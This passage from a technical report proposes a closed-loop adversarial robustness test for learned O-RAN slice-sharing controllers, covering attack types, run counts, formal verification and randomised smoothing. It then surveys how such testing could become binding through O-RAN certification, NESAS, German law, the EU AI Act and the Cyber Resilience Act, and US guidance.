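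Those measurements are comparable only if the test conditions are specified exactly. In ETSI's logging test for the Near-RT RIC, the tester simulates an overload and checks that the monitoring system raises an alert, but the test doesn't specify the level of overload. Two laboratories could use very different loads and both report a pass.

The table applies the test format to the slice-sharing xApp. It is an illustration, not a published test, and an operator would replace its numbers with values from its own network.

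| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The controller shall keep every slice above its service floor while an attacker alters the reported KPMs within the stated limits |
| Threat | T-AIML-EV-01 (evasion) |
| System under test | The xApp, with the RIC's limits on commands switched on |
| Purpose | Measure how often false KPMs push a slice below its floor |
| Preconditions | A signed model with a recorded hash; an emulated cell with 50 resource blocks and six phones; a set of traffic profiles; the tester has the model's weights |
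| Procedure | Run the cell 628 times for ten minutes without an attack, then 628 times with each of five attacks. Each attack lasts nine minutes, and the last minute shows the recovery |
| Service floor | eMBB gets at least 2.5 Mbit/s whenever it has data waiting; 99% of URLLC packets arrive within 200 milliseconds; 95% of mMTC packets arrive within 5 seconds |
| Failed run | Any slice is below its floor in more than 5% of one-second periods, or for more than 3 seconds in a row |
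| Expected result | At most two failed runs out of 628 for each attack, and better service than a simple queue rule when there is no attack |
| Evidence | Model hash, random seeds, configuration files, true and reported KPMs, and every command the xApp sent |

The tester should use only traffic profiles in which some division of the 50 blocks could meet all three floors. Otherwise, the xApp could fail the test just because the cell was too busy.

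#### What the attacker may change

The attacker may alter every report for all three slices, but may not delay or delete reports.

| KPM | Largest change to one report | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 10% of the true value | Physically possible for the cell |
| Queue length | 20% of the true value or 50 kilobytes, whichever is larger | Not below zero |
| Packets sent | 10% of the true value | Average packet size between 40 and 1,500 bytes |

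Queue length has a fixed allowance because 20% of an empty queue is zero, so a percentage limit alone would prevent the attacker from reporting a small queue when the real one is empty. The packet condition keeps the false figures consistent with each other. For example, if a slice reports 4 Mbit/s over 250 milliseconds, that amounts to 125,000 bytes, which takes at least 84 packets of 1,500 bytes.

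Ideally, the error limits should equal the largest errors that get past the platform's plausibility checks. An operator with better checks could then test against smaller errors. The tester should also repeat a few runs at two and three times the limits, because a controller that fails abruptly just beyond them is a worse choice than one that degrades slowly, even if both pass.

The fuzzing tool on ETSI's equipment list is of little use here. It alters captured network traffic and replays it to test how software handles unexpected messages, but a false queue length can arrive in a valid message. Because the O-DU is emulated, the emulator can report false figures over an authenticated E2 connection and keep the true ones in a separate log.

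#### Which attacks the tester uses

| Attack | Preparation | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Draw changes at random within the limits | Sensitivity to ordinary measurement errors |
| Constant bias | Understate the URLLC queue and overstate the eMBB queue in every report | Small errors that build up |
| Universal disturbance | Compute one pattern beforehand that does harm in most situations | An attack fast enough for short deadlines |
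| Learned attacker | Train a second model that earns a reward when a slice falls below its floor | Harmful sequences of reports |
| Tailored attack | Spend ten working days on an attack against this xApp's own defences | Defences that stop only familiar attacks |

The tester needs the weights, the input processing and the details of any detector to prepare the last three attacks well. A real attacker may have none of these but could spend several months copying the model, while the tester has a few weeks. The five attacks would find a backdoor only by luck.

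### Why accuracy on single decisions is a poor measure

Suppose a URLLC slice receives 1 Mbit/s of traffic. A good decision gives it enough resource blocks to send 1.5 Mbit/s, and a bad one gives it enough for only 0.5 Mbit/s. An xApp that decides every 250 milliseconds makes 2,400 decisions in ten minutes. If two such xApps each make 120 bad decisions in that time, both have an accuracy of 95%.

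The first xApp gets every twentieth decision wrong. Each mistake adds 0.125 megabits to the queue, and the next good decision clears it. No packet waits longer than 125 milliseconds.

The second xApp makes its 120 bad decisions in a row. The queue grows for 30 seconds and reaches 15 megabits, then takes another 30 seconds to clear. A packet that arrives halfway through the bad decisions waits 15 seconds. Customers served by the first xApp would notice nothing, while those served by the second would lose a time-critical service for about a minute.

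An attacker would aim for the second pattern, and the control loop can help the attack succeed. Once the queue is longer than any in the training data, the model may decide badly even when the reports are accurate. Testing accuracy on separate inputs would not reveal this.

Four closed-loop measures are more informative:

- the share of time each slice spends below its floor
- the longest unbroken period below the floor
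- the total shortfall, which adds up how far the service was below the floor and for how long
- the time the service takes to recover after the attack stops

The worked test uses the first two measures in its pass rule. The share of time is not enough by itself, because a 5% limit on a ten-minute run would allow a single 30-second outage. The tester should still record the other two measures, even though they do not decide the result. For instance, a slow recovery suggests that the operator should switch to a fallback controller after an attack instead of waiting for the xApp to settle.

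The tester should measure service at the phones or in the traffic generator rather than rely on the xApp's own inputs, which the attacker has altered. Lacava and colleagues' experiment showed that even the true queue length can fall while a customer's download nearly stops. Using the same random seeds for runs with and without an attack also helps, because any difference between matching runs is then due to the attack and the xApp's response to it.

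### How many runs are enough?

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

A laboratory that sees no failures in 299 runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Claim about the failure rate | Runs needed, with no failures | Time on one emulator |
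|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| Below 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 21 days |

The runs have to be independent. Each needs its own seed and traffic, and an online learner has to start from the same saved model every time. The 2,400 decisions in one run do not count as 2,400 trials, because each decision affects the next. A laboratory that counted them that way could wrongly claim a failure rate of about 0.1% after ten minutes of testing.

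A test that allows no failures would reject many good controllers. An xApp with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. A longer test that allows a few failures gives the same 95% confidence and rejects fewer good controllers.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that an xApp with a 0.1% rate passes | Chance that it passes for all five attacks |
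|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 65% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 88% |

The last column assumes that failures under different attacks are unrelated, so the worked test uses 628 runs for each condition. Including the runs without an attack, the total is 3,768, which takes about 26 days on one emulator or less than three days on ten. A full test is practical for a product sold to many operators but would be hard to repeat for an xApp that changes weekly, so it matters which changes to a model require a new test.

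The specification must also fix the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand. An xApp with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the supplier can retry, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts rises to about 23%.

These figures apply only to the attacks in the test. Suppose an xApp fails only when the errors form a pattern that random noise produces in one run out of 10,000. The random-noise test has a 6% chance of producing that pattern in 628 runs, so the xApp will probably pass. An attacker who discovers the pattern can use it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100%. The laboratory would do better to spend its time searching for harmful patterns than adding more random runs.

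### Attacks designed for the defence

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Suppose an xApp has a detector like MARRS, which flags a report when its rebuilding error E exceeds a threshold T. An ordinary attack looks for the change δ that does most harm, and the detector may catch it. An adaptive attacker looks instead for the change that maximises

harm(x + δ) − c × max(0, E(x + δ) − T)

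Here x is the true report and c is a penalty for being caught. The search now favours harmful changes that stay below the threshold. These changes might all evade a detector that catches every ordinary attack.

Image recognition has a long record of such failures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model much more robust, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defences, although the designers had generally tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

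The designers had usually been careful, but a fixed attack can fail even when a harmful input exists. The search may stop too early, or follow a gradient that the defence has flattened. Designers also have less reason to keep looking for weaknesses once their defence has passed the usual tests, while attackers still have strong reason to.

There is much less evidence from O-RAN, but it supports the same conclusion. Gajjar and colleagues report that their black-box attack remained effective against adversarial training and defensive distillation, even though they had adapted it mainly to O-RAN's deadlines and access rules.

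Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is too weak, and a test case could include them as checks on the tester's own work:

- A search with many steps does less harm than a search with one.
- An attack with full knowledge of the model does less harm than a black-box attack.
- Random changes cause failures that the search missed.
- Raising the limits on the attacker does not increase the harm.

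For the last check, the tester should switch off the RIC's limits on commands. With those limits on, a guaranteed share of ten blocks might protect the URLLC slice no matter how false the reports are, so the tester would learn little about how good the attack is.

The tailored attack in the worked test is harder to standardise than the other four, because its strength depends on who carries it out. One laboratory might find a weakness in two days that another misses in ten. A specification can set the testers' time, access and qualifications, and require them to publish their method. The results still won't be fully repeatable, but without the tailored attack, suppliers could design their controllers to pass a fixed set of attacks, and real attackers would have an advantage.

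### What can mathematics certify?

Two methods can cover every disturbance within a limit, including ones nobody has thought of. Both work best for single decisions by small models.

#### Formal verification

*Formal verification* proves that a model has a stated property for every input in a given range. For the xApp, the property might be that URLLC gets at least ten blocks whenever its true queue exceeds 1 megabyte, for any false reports within the limits.

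The quickest methods calculate the range of possible values at each step of the network. Suppose a tiny network computes this score from a queue q and a throughput t, and gives URLLC more blocks if the score exceeds 0.4:

score = max(0, q − t) + t

Let q lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and t between 0.2 and 0.4. Then q − t lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and adding t gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9. Because this range extends below 0.4, the method can't prove that the score is always at least 0.4. The property does hold, since q is always greater than t, so the score equals q and never falls below 0.5. The calculation misses this because it treats the t in each term as if it could vary independently.

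Exact methods avoid this by treating each "max" as two cases. The number of cases can double with every unit, so 20 units may produce over a million, but clever search makes many problems manageable. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 such units. The small networks in slice-sharing xApps may be feasible to verify this way, while the large image networks that Gajjar and colleagues used would be much harder.

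To prove that customers get their service over ten minutes, a verifier needs more than a proof about one decision. It also needs a model of the traffic, the scheduler and the radio channel, and has to follow the range of possible states from one decision to the next. Overestimates of that range compound, so if it grows by 10% too much at each decision, it is about 117 times too wide after 50 decisions, which take only 12.5 seconds.

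Formal verification is more useful for the limits around the model. An engineer can prove quite easily that the RIC never passes on a command with fewer than ten blocks for URLLC, whatever the model does. Ten blocks may still be too few if the phones have a poor signal, so the minimum level of service also needs testing.

#### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* takes a different approach. The controller adds random noise to its inputs many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. Small changes to the input can't alter that vote very much. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change the vote can withstand. If a share p of the noisy copies gives the winning answer, no disturbance shorter than this distance can change it:

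R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With inputs scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 and p = 90%, R is 0.128. R limits the combined change to all inputs, so the change allowed to each one shrinks as inputs are added. If three KPMs all change by the same amount, each may move by 0.074. Tsampazi and colleagues' design takes ten successive readings of three KPMs, which makes 30 inputs, and each may then move by only 0.023. For a long queue, this is far less than the 20% change in the worked test.

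Adding more noise lets the guarantee cover a larger disturbance, but the model then works from less accurate data. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed controller, so the operator has to run that version. A small model should be able to process a hundred noisy copies for each decision, with one decision every 250 milliseconds, but a large model probably could not. Because p is an estimate, the tester has to use a lower confidence bound for it.

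Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended the idea to controllers in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their guarantee covers a whole sequence of decisions and an attacker who reacts to events. If a smoothed controller meets its target with probability p when nobody attacks, then under attack the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B, the combined size of all the disturbances, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table assumes p = 99%, σ = 0.1 and a disturbance of 0.05 in each false report.

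| False reports | Duration at 250 ms per report | Guaranteed chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 seconds | 97% |
| 5 | 1.25 seconds | 89% |
| 20 | 5 seconds | 54% |
| 40 | 10 seconds | 20% |

The true chance may be much higher, because the guarantee covers the worst case. But the guaranteed chance is practically zero after nine minutes of false reports. Smoothing could certify that an xApp tolerates a short burst of false data, which would be useful if a detector reliably stopped attacks within a second or two. It can't replace the worked test for longer attacks.

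#### ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1 (2021) is a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) is a standard on using formal methods. It distinguishes several properties a tester might examine, including stability (whether the output stays the same across a range of inputs), sensitivity (how much the output varies) and reachability (whether a system under the network's control can get into an unwanted state). ISO has been developing a third part, on statistical methods.

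An O-RAN specification could use this vocabulary and require suppliers to follow part 2 when they claim a formal proof. Reachability is the closest match for a slice falling below its floor. WG11 would have to set the limits for false queue lengths and the minimum throughput for eMBB, because the series is meant for all kinds of neural network and doesn't specify them.

### Existing proposals and facilities

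In *AI Testing Framework for Next-G O-RAN Networks*, Tang, Shah and colleagues (2022) proposed a system that could carry out much of the worked test. They pointed out that O-RAN's specifications described how to train AI models but not how to test the RICs' operation.

1. The tester writes a configuration file, which describes the setup, and a script, which lists the test actions in order.
2. A server checks the script and sends the actions to one or more programs called actors.
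3. Each actor exercises the xApp or rApp in one of two ways. It can run on the RIC as a test application and send data directly, or it can control a software-defined radio that behaves like a phone.
4. The server collects the results, writes a report and stores the settings so that others can repeat the test.

Several actors can take part in one test. For example, they could test a scheduler by requesting radio resources with different priorities at the same time. Tang and colleagues also suggest extending the design to coordinated attacks, in which the actors exchange messages.

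Testing with software-defined radios is particularly useful because, unlike an emulator that only reports false KPMs, it could show whether a real phone can produce the kind of false inputs that Habler and colleagues fed directly to a signal classifier.

The framework includes four ways to find weaknesses. Sensitivity analysis changes one or a few conditions at a time and compares the response with what an expert expects. AI fuzzing uses methods such as genetic algorithms to look for inputs near the points where decisions change. Adversarial learning generates difficult signals, and reinforcement learning trains a tester that improves as it observes the system's responses. The learned attacker in the worked test is an example of such a tester.

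Tang and colleagues describe a design but report no results from testing an xApp. The AI testers need their own training data and considerable computing power to train, which they name as practical problems. They define robustness to cover invalid inputs and valid inputs with added noise, but they set no limits on the noise, no minimum level of service and no criterion for passing. The framework provides a way to run tests, but a standards body would still have to decide what counts as passing.

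More recent work seems to be moving in the same direction. Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *2026.02 IORS* (2026), an American government laboratory's notes on an open RAN symposium, summarises a proposal to validate telecoms AI throughout its life, from design and testing before deployment to monitoring and retirement. The qualities to evaluate include robustness and security, and the proposal covers both black-box tests and white-box tests, which examine a model's structure and parameters. The symposium also covered testing AI in the RAN with a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of a particular network. This could provide the closed loop that the worked test needs.

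O-RAN's test programme has laboratories and some test material that a robustness test could use. Suppliers can take products to Open Testing and Integration Centres, independent sites that follow O-RAN's guidelines. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's end-to-end test specification, at version 10 in July 2026, treats the whole system as a black box and includes performance tests based on traffic profiles. A robustness test could reuse those profiles and add false KPMs. The ALLIANCE's summary of version 13 of the security tests mainly covers encryption, certificates and the link to the O-RU, and mentions no test of a learned model. The summary may already be out of date, since O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Statements and Announcements* (2026) lists another 66 new or updated documents in October.

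### Gaming, secrecy, realism and lost performance

Suppliers will tune their products to any published test. Some tuning is welcome, because an xApp that learns to cope with a constant bias in its queue reports is safer against that attack. The danger is a product that recognises the test's six phones and traffic profiles but does badly elsewhere. A laboratory can publish the method and the limits but keep some traffic profiles and seeds private, and replace them regularly. If an xApp fails none of 628 runs on the public profiles but 15 on the private ones, the supplier has probably tuned it to the test. The supplier could still learn about the private profiles by submitting many versions, so the laboratory should limit the number of attempts and release only the overall result.

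Suppliers also have good reason to protect their models, which may be their most valuable property. The laboratory could sign a confidentiality agreement or test the model under supervision on the supplier's premises. If a supplier still refuses, the laboratory can train a substitute model and use it to design attacks on the real one. Gajjar and colleagues found that their black-box attack performed on par with leading attacks that use full knowledge of the model, so a black-box test could be reasonable. It is only a second choice because their evidence comes from classifiers rather than a slice-sharing controller. The result also shows that secrecy protects a supplier less than it might hope once another application can observe the model running.

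An emulator may make the test too easy or too hard if it doesn't reproduce real conditions, in which phones move behind buildings, traffic comes in bursts, and reports arrive late. The tester can check the emulator by running recorded traffic from a real cell through it and comparing the resulting KPMs with the real cell's. A smaller test with real radios provides a second check. If 59 runs, which take about ten hours, produce no failures, the laboratory can claim a failure rate below 5% on that equipment. If the emulator predicted almost no failures but the radio test produces several, the laboratory should doubt the emulator before certifying the controller. The certificate should also state the test conditions, because a result for six phones offers little assurance about a cell with 200.

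The last problem is that a controller can be robust simply because it ignores its KPMs. One that always gives the three slices equal shares is unaffected by false KPMs, but it never lets eMBB use more than about 17 of the 50 blocks, even when the other slices are idle. An xApp working within the permission limits suggested earlier could give eMBB 35. The worked test therefore also requires the xApp to outperform a simple queue rule when there is no attack, since otherwise the operator has no reason to buy a learned controller.

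Many xApps will fall between these extremes, and adversarial training may improve service under attack but worsen it at other times. The laboratory should report figures for both conditions and leave the choice to the operator. An operator whose URLLC slice serves ambulances might accept a 10% loss of video throughput for a lower failure rate, while one whose cell covers a football stadium might not.

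## Who could make robustness testing binding?

Operators could make robustness testing binding soonest, by refusing to buy any learned xApp that has not passed a test. The O-RAN ALLIANCE is best placed to write that test, and a government could then make it compulsory, as Germany already does for other 5G equipment. As of October 2026, there was no public sign that any of them had taken these steps for a learned controller. European law will impose general robustness duties on some AI systems from December 2027, but most xApps probably fall outside them.

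### How a voluntary specification comes to bind

A "shall" requirement in an O-RAN specification binds only suppliers that claim conformity, so someone has to give them a reason to claim it. This is usually done in four ways.

- *Purchase contracts.* The operator makes conformity a condition of sale, and a court can enforce it like any other promise.
- *Certification.* An independent body confirms that a product conforms. This is voluntary until a buyer or a law asks for the certificate.
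- *Adoption by another standards body.* Publication by ETSI or ATIS gives a text a status that contracts and laws can cite, but does not oblige anyone to follow it.
- *Law.* A legislature can require a named standard, or set a general duty and accept conformity with a standard as evidence that a company has met it.

Operators could make robustness testing binding through their purchase contracts, without a new institution. According to Broadband Breakfast's *8 Years After Its Founding at Mobile World Congress, Can Open RAN* (2026), a Deutsche Telekom executive said at a conference in March 2026 that the company was preparing to buy for all its European markets through a request for proposals that treats each component separately. A buyer of that size could require any learned xApp to pass a robustness test, and suppliers would have to decide whether the sale was worth the cost of passing.

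Operators have also written requirements together. Deutsche Telekom's *Providers expand common understanding of Open RAN requirements* describes a joint list of technical priorities, first published in June 2021. The list's second release concentrates on intelligence, orchestration, transport and cloud infrastructure. The same group published a security paper. A shared robustness clause would save suppliers from having to run a different test for each customer, and it would help small operators, which have little power to impose their own terms.

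But a contract protects only the operator that signs it. Its terms are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the test was strict or whether the operator waived it to meet a launch date.

### The O-RAN Security Assurance Program

Certification could make results comparable across operators. WG11 and the O-RAN ALLIANCE's test group began designing the Security Assurance Program in September 2024, and the ALLIANCE later established it with the GSMA's NESAS. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, operators want tests that third parties can use to certify a supplier's product.

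Under NESAS, independent auditors assess how a supplier develops and maintains its products, and a qualified laboratory tests them. The GSMA issued version 3.0 of the framework on 20 February 2025, along with new audit guidelines. GSMA's *FS.50 v2.0* (2025) includes a worked example of a SCAS requirement and its test case.

According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, the O-RAN SCAS for the O-RU, published in July 2026, identifies the security requirements that apply to the O-RU and the matching subset of WG11's test cases. It is designed for reuse in other schemes, including GSMA NESAS and the German government's version of it. The ALLIANCE also added a security certificate for the O-RU to its certification procedures, with a standard form for suppliers to declare what their products support. Since a SCAS of this kind draws on existing requirements and tests, it can't contain a robustness test until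 WG11 has written one.

Some O-RAN laboratories already have experience with security assurance testing. TechAfrica News (2024) reported that CableLabs had run automated 3GPP security assurance tests on a base station at the Kyrio Open Test and Integration Center. Those tests cover the base station's own security functions, so the laboratory would need new skills to attack a model.

#### Is there a SCAS for the Near-RT RIC or xApps?

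None appears in the ALLIANCE's public plans, which cover only the O-RU, the O-DU and the management layer. In August, O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026) listed a SCAS for the O-DU among 67 documents awaiting approval, with publication due in October. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *News & Events* announced 66 documents on 11 October, including five new titles that it did not name. The O-DU document is probably among them, but one of the 67 seems to have been left out.

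The planned SCAS for the management layer is the most relevant to learned control, because that layer includes the Non-RT RIC. It could cover how the platform verifies rApps and restricts their access. Nothing in the public plan suggests that it will include tests of the decisions an rApp makes.

### What would adding a learned-controller test take?

WG11 would need to make several changes, and the GSMA and the laboratories would have to follow.

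1. WG11 replaces the item "Robust AI/ML models" with a requirement that states the largest false inputs and the service each slice must still receive.
2. WG11 adds a matching case to its test specification, such as the closed-loop test for the slice-sharing xApp.
3. WG11 writes a SCAS that selects the requirement and the test, either for xApps or for the Near-RT RIC.
4. Several laboratories run the test on the same xApp. If one passes it and another fails it, WG11 tightens the instructions.
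5. The NESAS audit expands to cover training records, retraining and the approval of new model versions.

The audit matters because a laboratory can't see most of this from the finished product. It is also well suited to checking for the process weaknesses that allow a backdoor.

Agreeing on the numbers would probably take longer than getting the documents approved. For the O-RU certificate, about 22 months passed between the start of the programme and the first SCAS, and the O-RU is much easier to test than a learned controller. The ALLIANCE publishes three sets of documents a year, and each set takes three to four months to pass through the technical group, a steering committee, a 60-day review of intellectual property rights and the board. If WG11 finished the requirement, the test and the SCAS together, all three could be published within four months. If it finished one for each set,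 publishing them all would take about a year.

3GPP's experience is similar. The record for 3GPP's *Security Assurance Specification (SCAS) for the next generation Node B (gNodeB)* (2018) shows that it created the document in March 2018 and put it under formal change control almost 15 months later, in June 2019.

WG11 would also have to decide what to certify. An xApp's robustness depends partly on the RIC, whose limits on commands can prevent the worst decisions. With ten RIC products and 20 xApps, testing every combination would take 200 tests. It would take only 30 to certify that each RIC enforces a standard set of limits and to test each xApp once on a reference RIC with those limits switched on. The certificate should list the limits, because an operator that loosened them would be running an untested combination.

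### Germany's certification duty

Germany is an example of how a SCAS can become compulsory. The BSI, the federal office for information security, says that the country's Telecommunications Act has required critical components to be certified before their first use in public 5G networks since 1 January 2026. Operators identify their critical components from the regulator's list of critical functions, according to BSI's *Studies about appropriate security requirements in public 5G mobile networks in Germany*.

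The certification duty also applies only to newly introduced products whose functions have a security assessment document approved by the BSI, according to DENOG's *Certification of Network Products for Application in German Public Mobile Networks* (2024). The BSI lists the available documents in an annex to its technical guideline TR-03163 and updates the list continuously. If the regulator's list covered RAN control and the BSI approved a SCAS for it, the duty could extend to xApps without a new act of parliament. With no SCAS to approve, laboratories have nothing to certify an xApp against.

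The trade association Bitkom (2025) explains that the guideline allows three schemes: the German version of NESAS, the international Common Criteria, and BSZ, a faster German procedure. The BSI permits only its own version of NESAS for the core network and the software that manages virtual network functions. It has added a systematic search for vulnerabilities to that version and adapts the tests to the product's security features. Both changes would suit a learned controller, because its testers need to look for weaknesses beyond a fixed checklist.

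Mavenir (2026) received the first certificate for a critical 5G core component, which it announced on 15 June, five and a half months after the duty began. The certified product helps core network functions find one another and is unrelated to learned control. The certificate applies to a specific release, "CC 24.4.2 p4", which would be a problem for a model that changes often. If an xApp's weights changed every week and each version needed the full robustness test, which takes about 26 days on one emulator, the certificate would always be out of date. The scheme would therefore need retest rules like those suggested earlier for retrained models.

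The German duty also excludes private 5G networks on company sites, according to Mobile Europe, although a factory may depend on its slices more than any phone customer does. The rules may change, because the regulator invited comments until 16 January 2026 on a new draft security catalogue and a new list of critical functions, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

### ITU-T X.2211

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a draft Recommendation on AI security that could become a reference for many governments. The agency's security study group "determined" the draft, X.2211, *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems*, at its June meeting (ITU-T, 2026).

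In ITU procedure, determination means that the group considers a text ready for consultation with member states. Approval comes later, usually at the group's next meeting, and there is none in the June record. Only ITU members can read the text, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a measurable robustness requirement. The title suggests that it covers all AI systems, like EN 304 223. Even an approved Recommendation is voluntary unless a country adopts it in law or a buyer puts it in a contract.

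### Is a network controller high-risk under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. One high-risk category covers AI meant for use as a *safety component* in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act takes its definition of that infrastructure from an earlier directive, which includes providers of public electronic communications networks. A public mobile network therefore qualifies, but it is disputed whether a controller is a safety component.

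The case for high-risk status starts with the Act's definition of a safety component, which covers any component that performs a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A slice-sharing xApp that starves the URLLC slice could delay messages between an ambulance and a hospital, and a power-saving rApp that switches off the wrong cells could leave people without a signal for an emergency call. A single faulty model could cause such failures in every cell it controls.

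The case against relies on the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. They describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but that it does not need to function. The examples are monitors for water pressure and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An ordinary slice-sharing xApp does not protect anything in this sense, because it divides capacity to improve service, much as a scheduler does. The recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so a system like MARRS, which detects false measurements, would probably be excluded too.

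O-RAN's design gives some support to each side. Base stations have to keep working without the Near-RT RIC, so the network doesn't strictly need an xApp, which fits one part of the description in the recitals. But this ability to fall back also weakens the claim that an xApp's failure would endanger anyone, at least if the RIC detects the failure and the fallback takes over.

The recitals guide interpretation and can't override the definition, but an xApp that only shares capacity among ordinary customers is probably not high-risk, while one that a supplier sells to guarantee capacity for emergency services probably is. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the supplier states in its instructions and sales material. A supplier could therefore exclude emergency use in writing, and an operator that used the xApp that way anyway could take on the supplier's duties.

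The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws, one of which covers radio equipment. This rule might apply to AI built into an O-RU, but it fits poorly with an xApp sold separately for a general computing platform.

#### What Article 15 would require

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. This list is unusually close to the attacks on learned controllers. Suppliers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, so a RIC that falls back to fixed shares would count in their favour. If a system keeps learning, the supplier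 also has to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This would apply to an online learner like Barker and colleagues' xApp.

Article 15 doesn't specify how false a queue report may be or how much service must survive. Suppliers were meant to get such detail from *harmonised standards*, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a supplier that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that alone doesn't create this presumption.

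The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards and then aimed for late 2026. Partly because of the delay, the EU postponed the duties for critical infrastructure and similar uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then will generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early. The standards will have to suit medical software as well as xApps, so even when complete they are unlikely to contain a usable pass mark for a RAN controller.

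Even with high-risk status under the AI Act, a system for critical infrastructure is assessed by its own supplier, who declares that it conforms without involving an outside laboratory. A regulator can ask for the evidence and impose fines, but usually only after the product is on the market. An independent O-RAN test would therefore add a check that the Act does not require.

### The Cyber Resilience Act reaches more xApps

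The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, whether or not they use AI. An xApp sold in the EU would normally qualify. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Suppliers will have to assess risks, deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect data and programs from unauthorised changes, keep a software bill of materials, and provide security updates during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

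The argument over safety components doesn't arise under this law, but the law is less specific about models. It requires suppliers to protect data from manipulation and keep essential functions available, but it doesn't mention false KPMs from an authenticated cell. A supplier could satisfy an assessor with signatures and access control without ever measuring how an attack changes its model's decisions.

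For a product that is high-risk under the AI Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if the supplier's declaration shows the necessary level of protection. The supplier must still meet the article's robustness and accuracy requirements separately.

Most suppliers can assess their own products under the Cyber Resilience Act too. But suppliers of certain "important" products, including network management systems, need an outside assessor if they don't follow a suitable harmonised standard. A management layer probably belongs in this group. A Near-RT RIC might, since it controls network equipment, but a single xApp is less likely to.

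An operator that writes an xApp for its own network and never supplies it to anyone else would normally fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act, however, also covers systems that a company develops and puts into service for its own use.

### The United States prefers guidance and purchasing

The US agencies NSA and CISA identified the problem early. Their 2022 paper, *Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations*, included sections on xApps, rApps and machine learning, and an appendix of published attacks on AI in the RAN. Its general advice was to adopt the best practices of the wider technology industry. The agencies issued the paper for information only and imposed no duties.

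American guidance has since influenced O-RAN's specifications, although no law required it. The O-RAN ALLIANCE reports that its security specifications reached the "Initial" level of CISA's zero trust maturity model in March 2026. Reaching that level is evidence of progress on access control and monitoring, but it does not show that an xApp makes safe decisions.

NIST is looking at how the government itself could use the specifications. The goals in NIST's *Advanced Security Architectures for Next Generation Wireless* include evaluating O-RAN's certification process and test centres, finding gaps that matter to the government, and contributing to the specifications to fill them. NIST's draft *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies* (2026), published in September, relates components that conform to O-RAN's security specifications to the outcomes in NIST's general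 cybersecurity framework. Agencies that deploy O-RAN have to include it in their risk management programmes. The comment period runs until 2 November, so a request for a measurable robustness requirement could still affect the final version.

A separate NIST draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies the same framework to AI across all sectors. Such a profile helps an organisation set priorities, but it cannot replace a test with a pass mark.

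The United States is willing to compel telecoms carriers to act when the concern is who made their equipment. A federal programme reimburses carriers for removing equipment made by suppliers the government considers national security risks, mainly Huawei and ZTE, according to Broadband Breakfast. Removing that equipment does not fix a weak AI model from a trusted supplier.

The Global Coalition on Telecommunications, a group of governments that includes the United States, Japan and Canada, favours industry-led certification. In its principles, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the coalition accepts that some governments may require certified products for public bodies and the military. It also wants tests to build on the work of 3GPP and the O-RAN ALLIANCE and to avoid regional versions where possible, according to its text on Canada's government site.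 A robustness test in WG11's own test specification would fit these principles better than one written by a single regulator.

### Comparing the routes

The times below are estimates based on how long similar steps have taken.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Technical competence |
|---|---|---|---|
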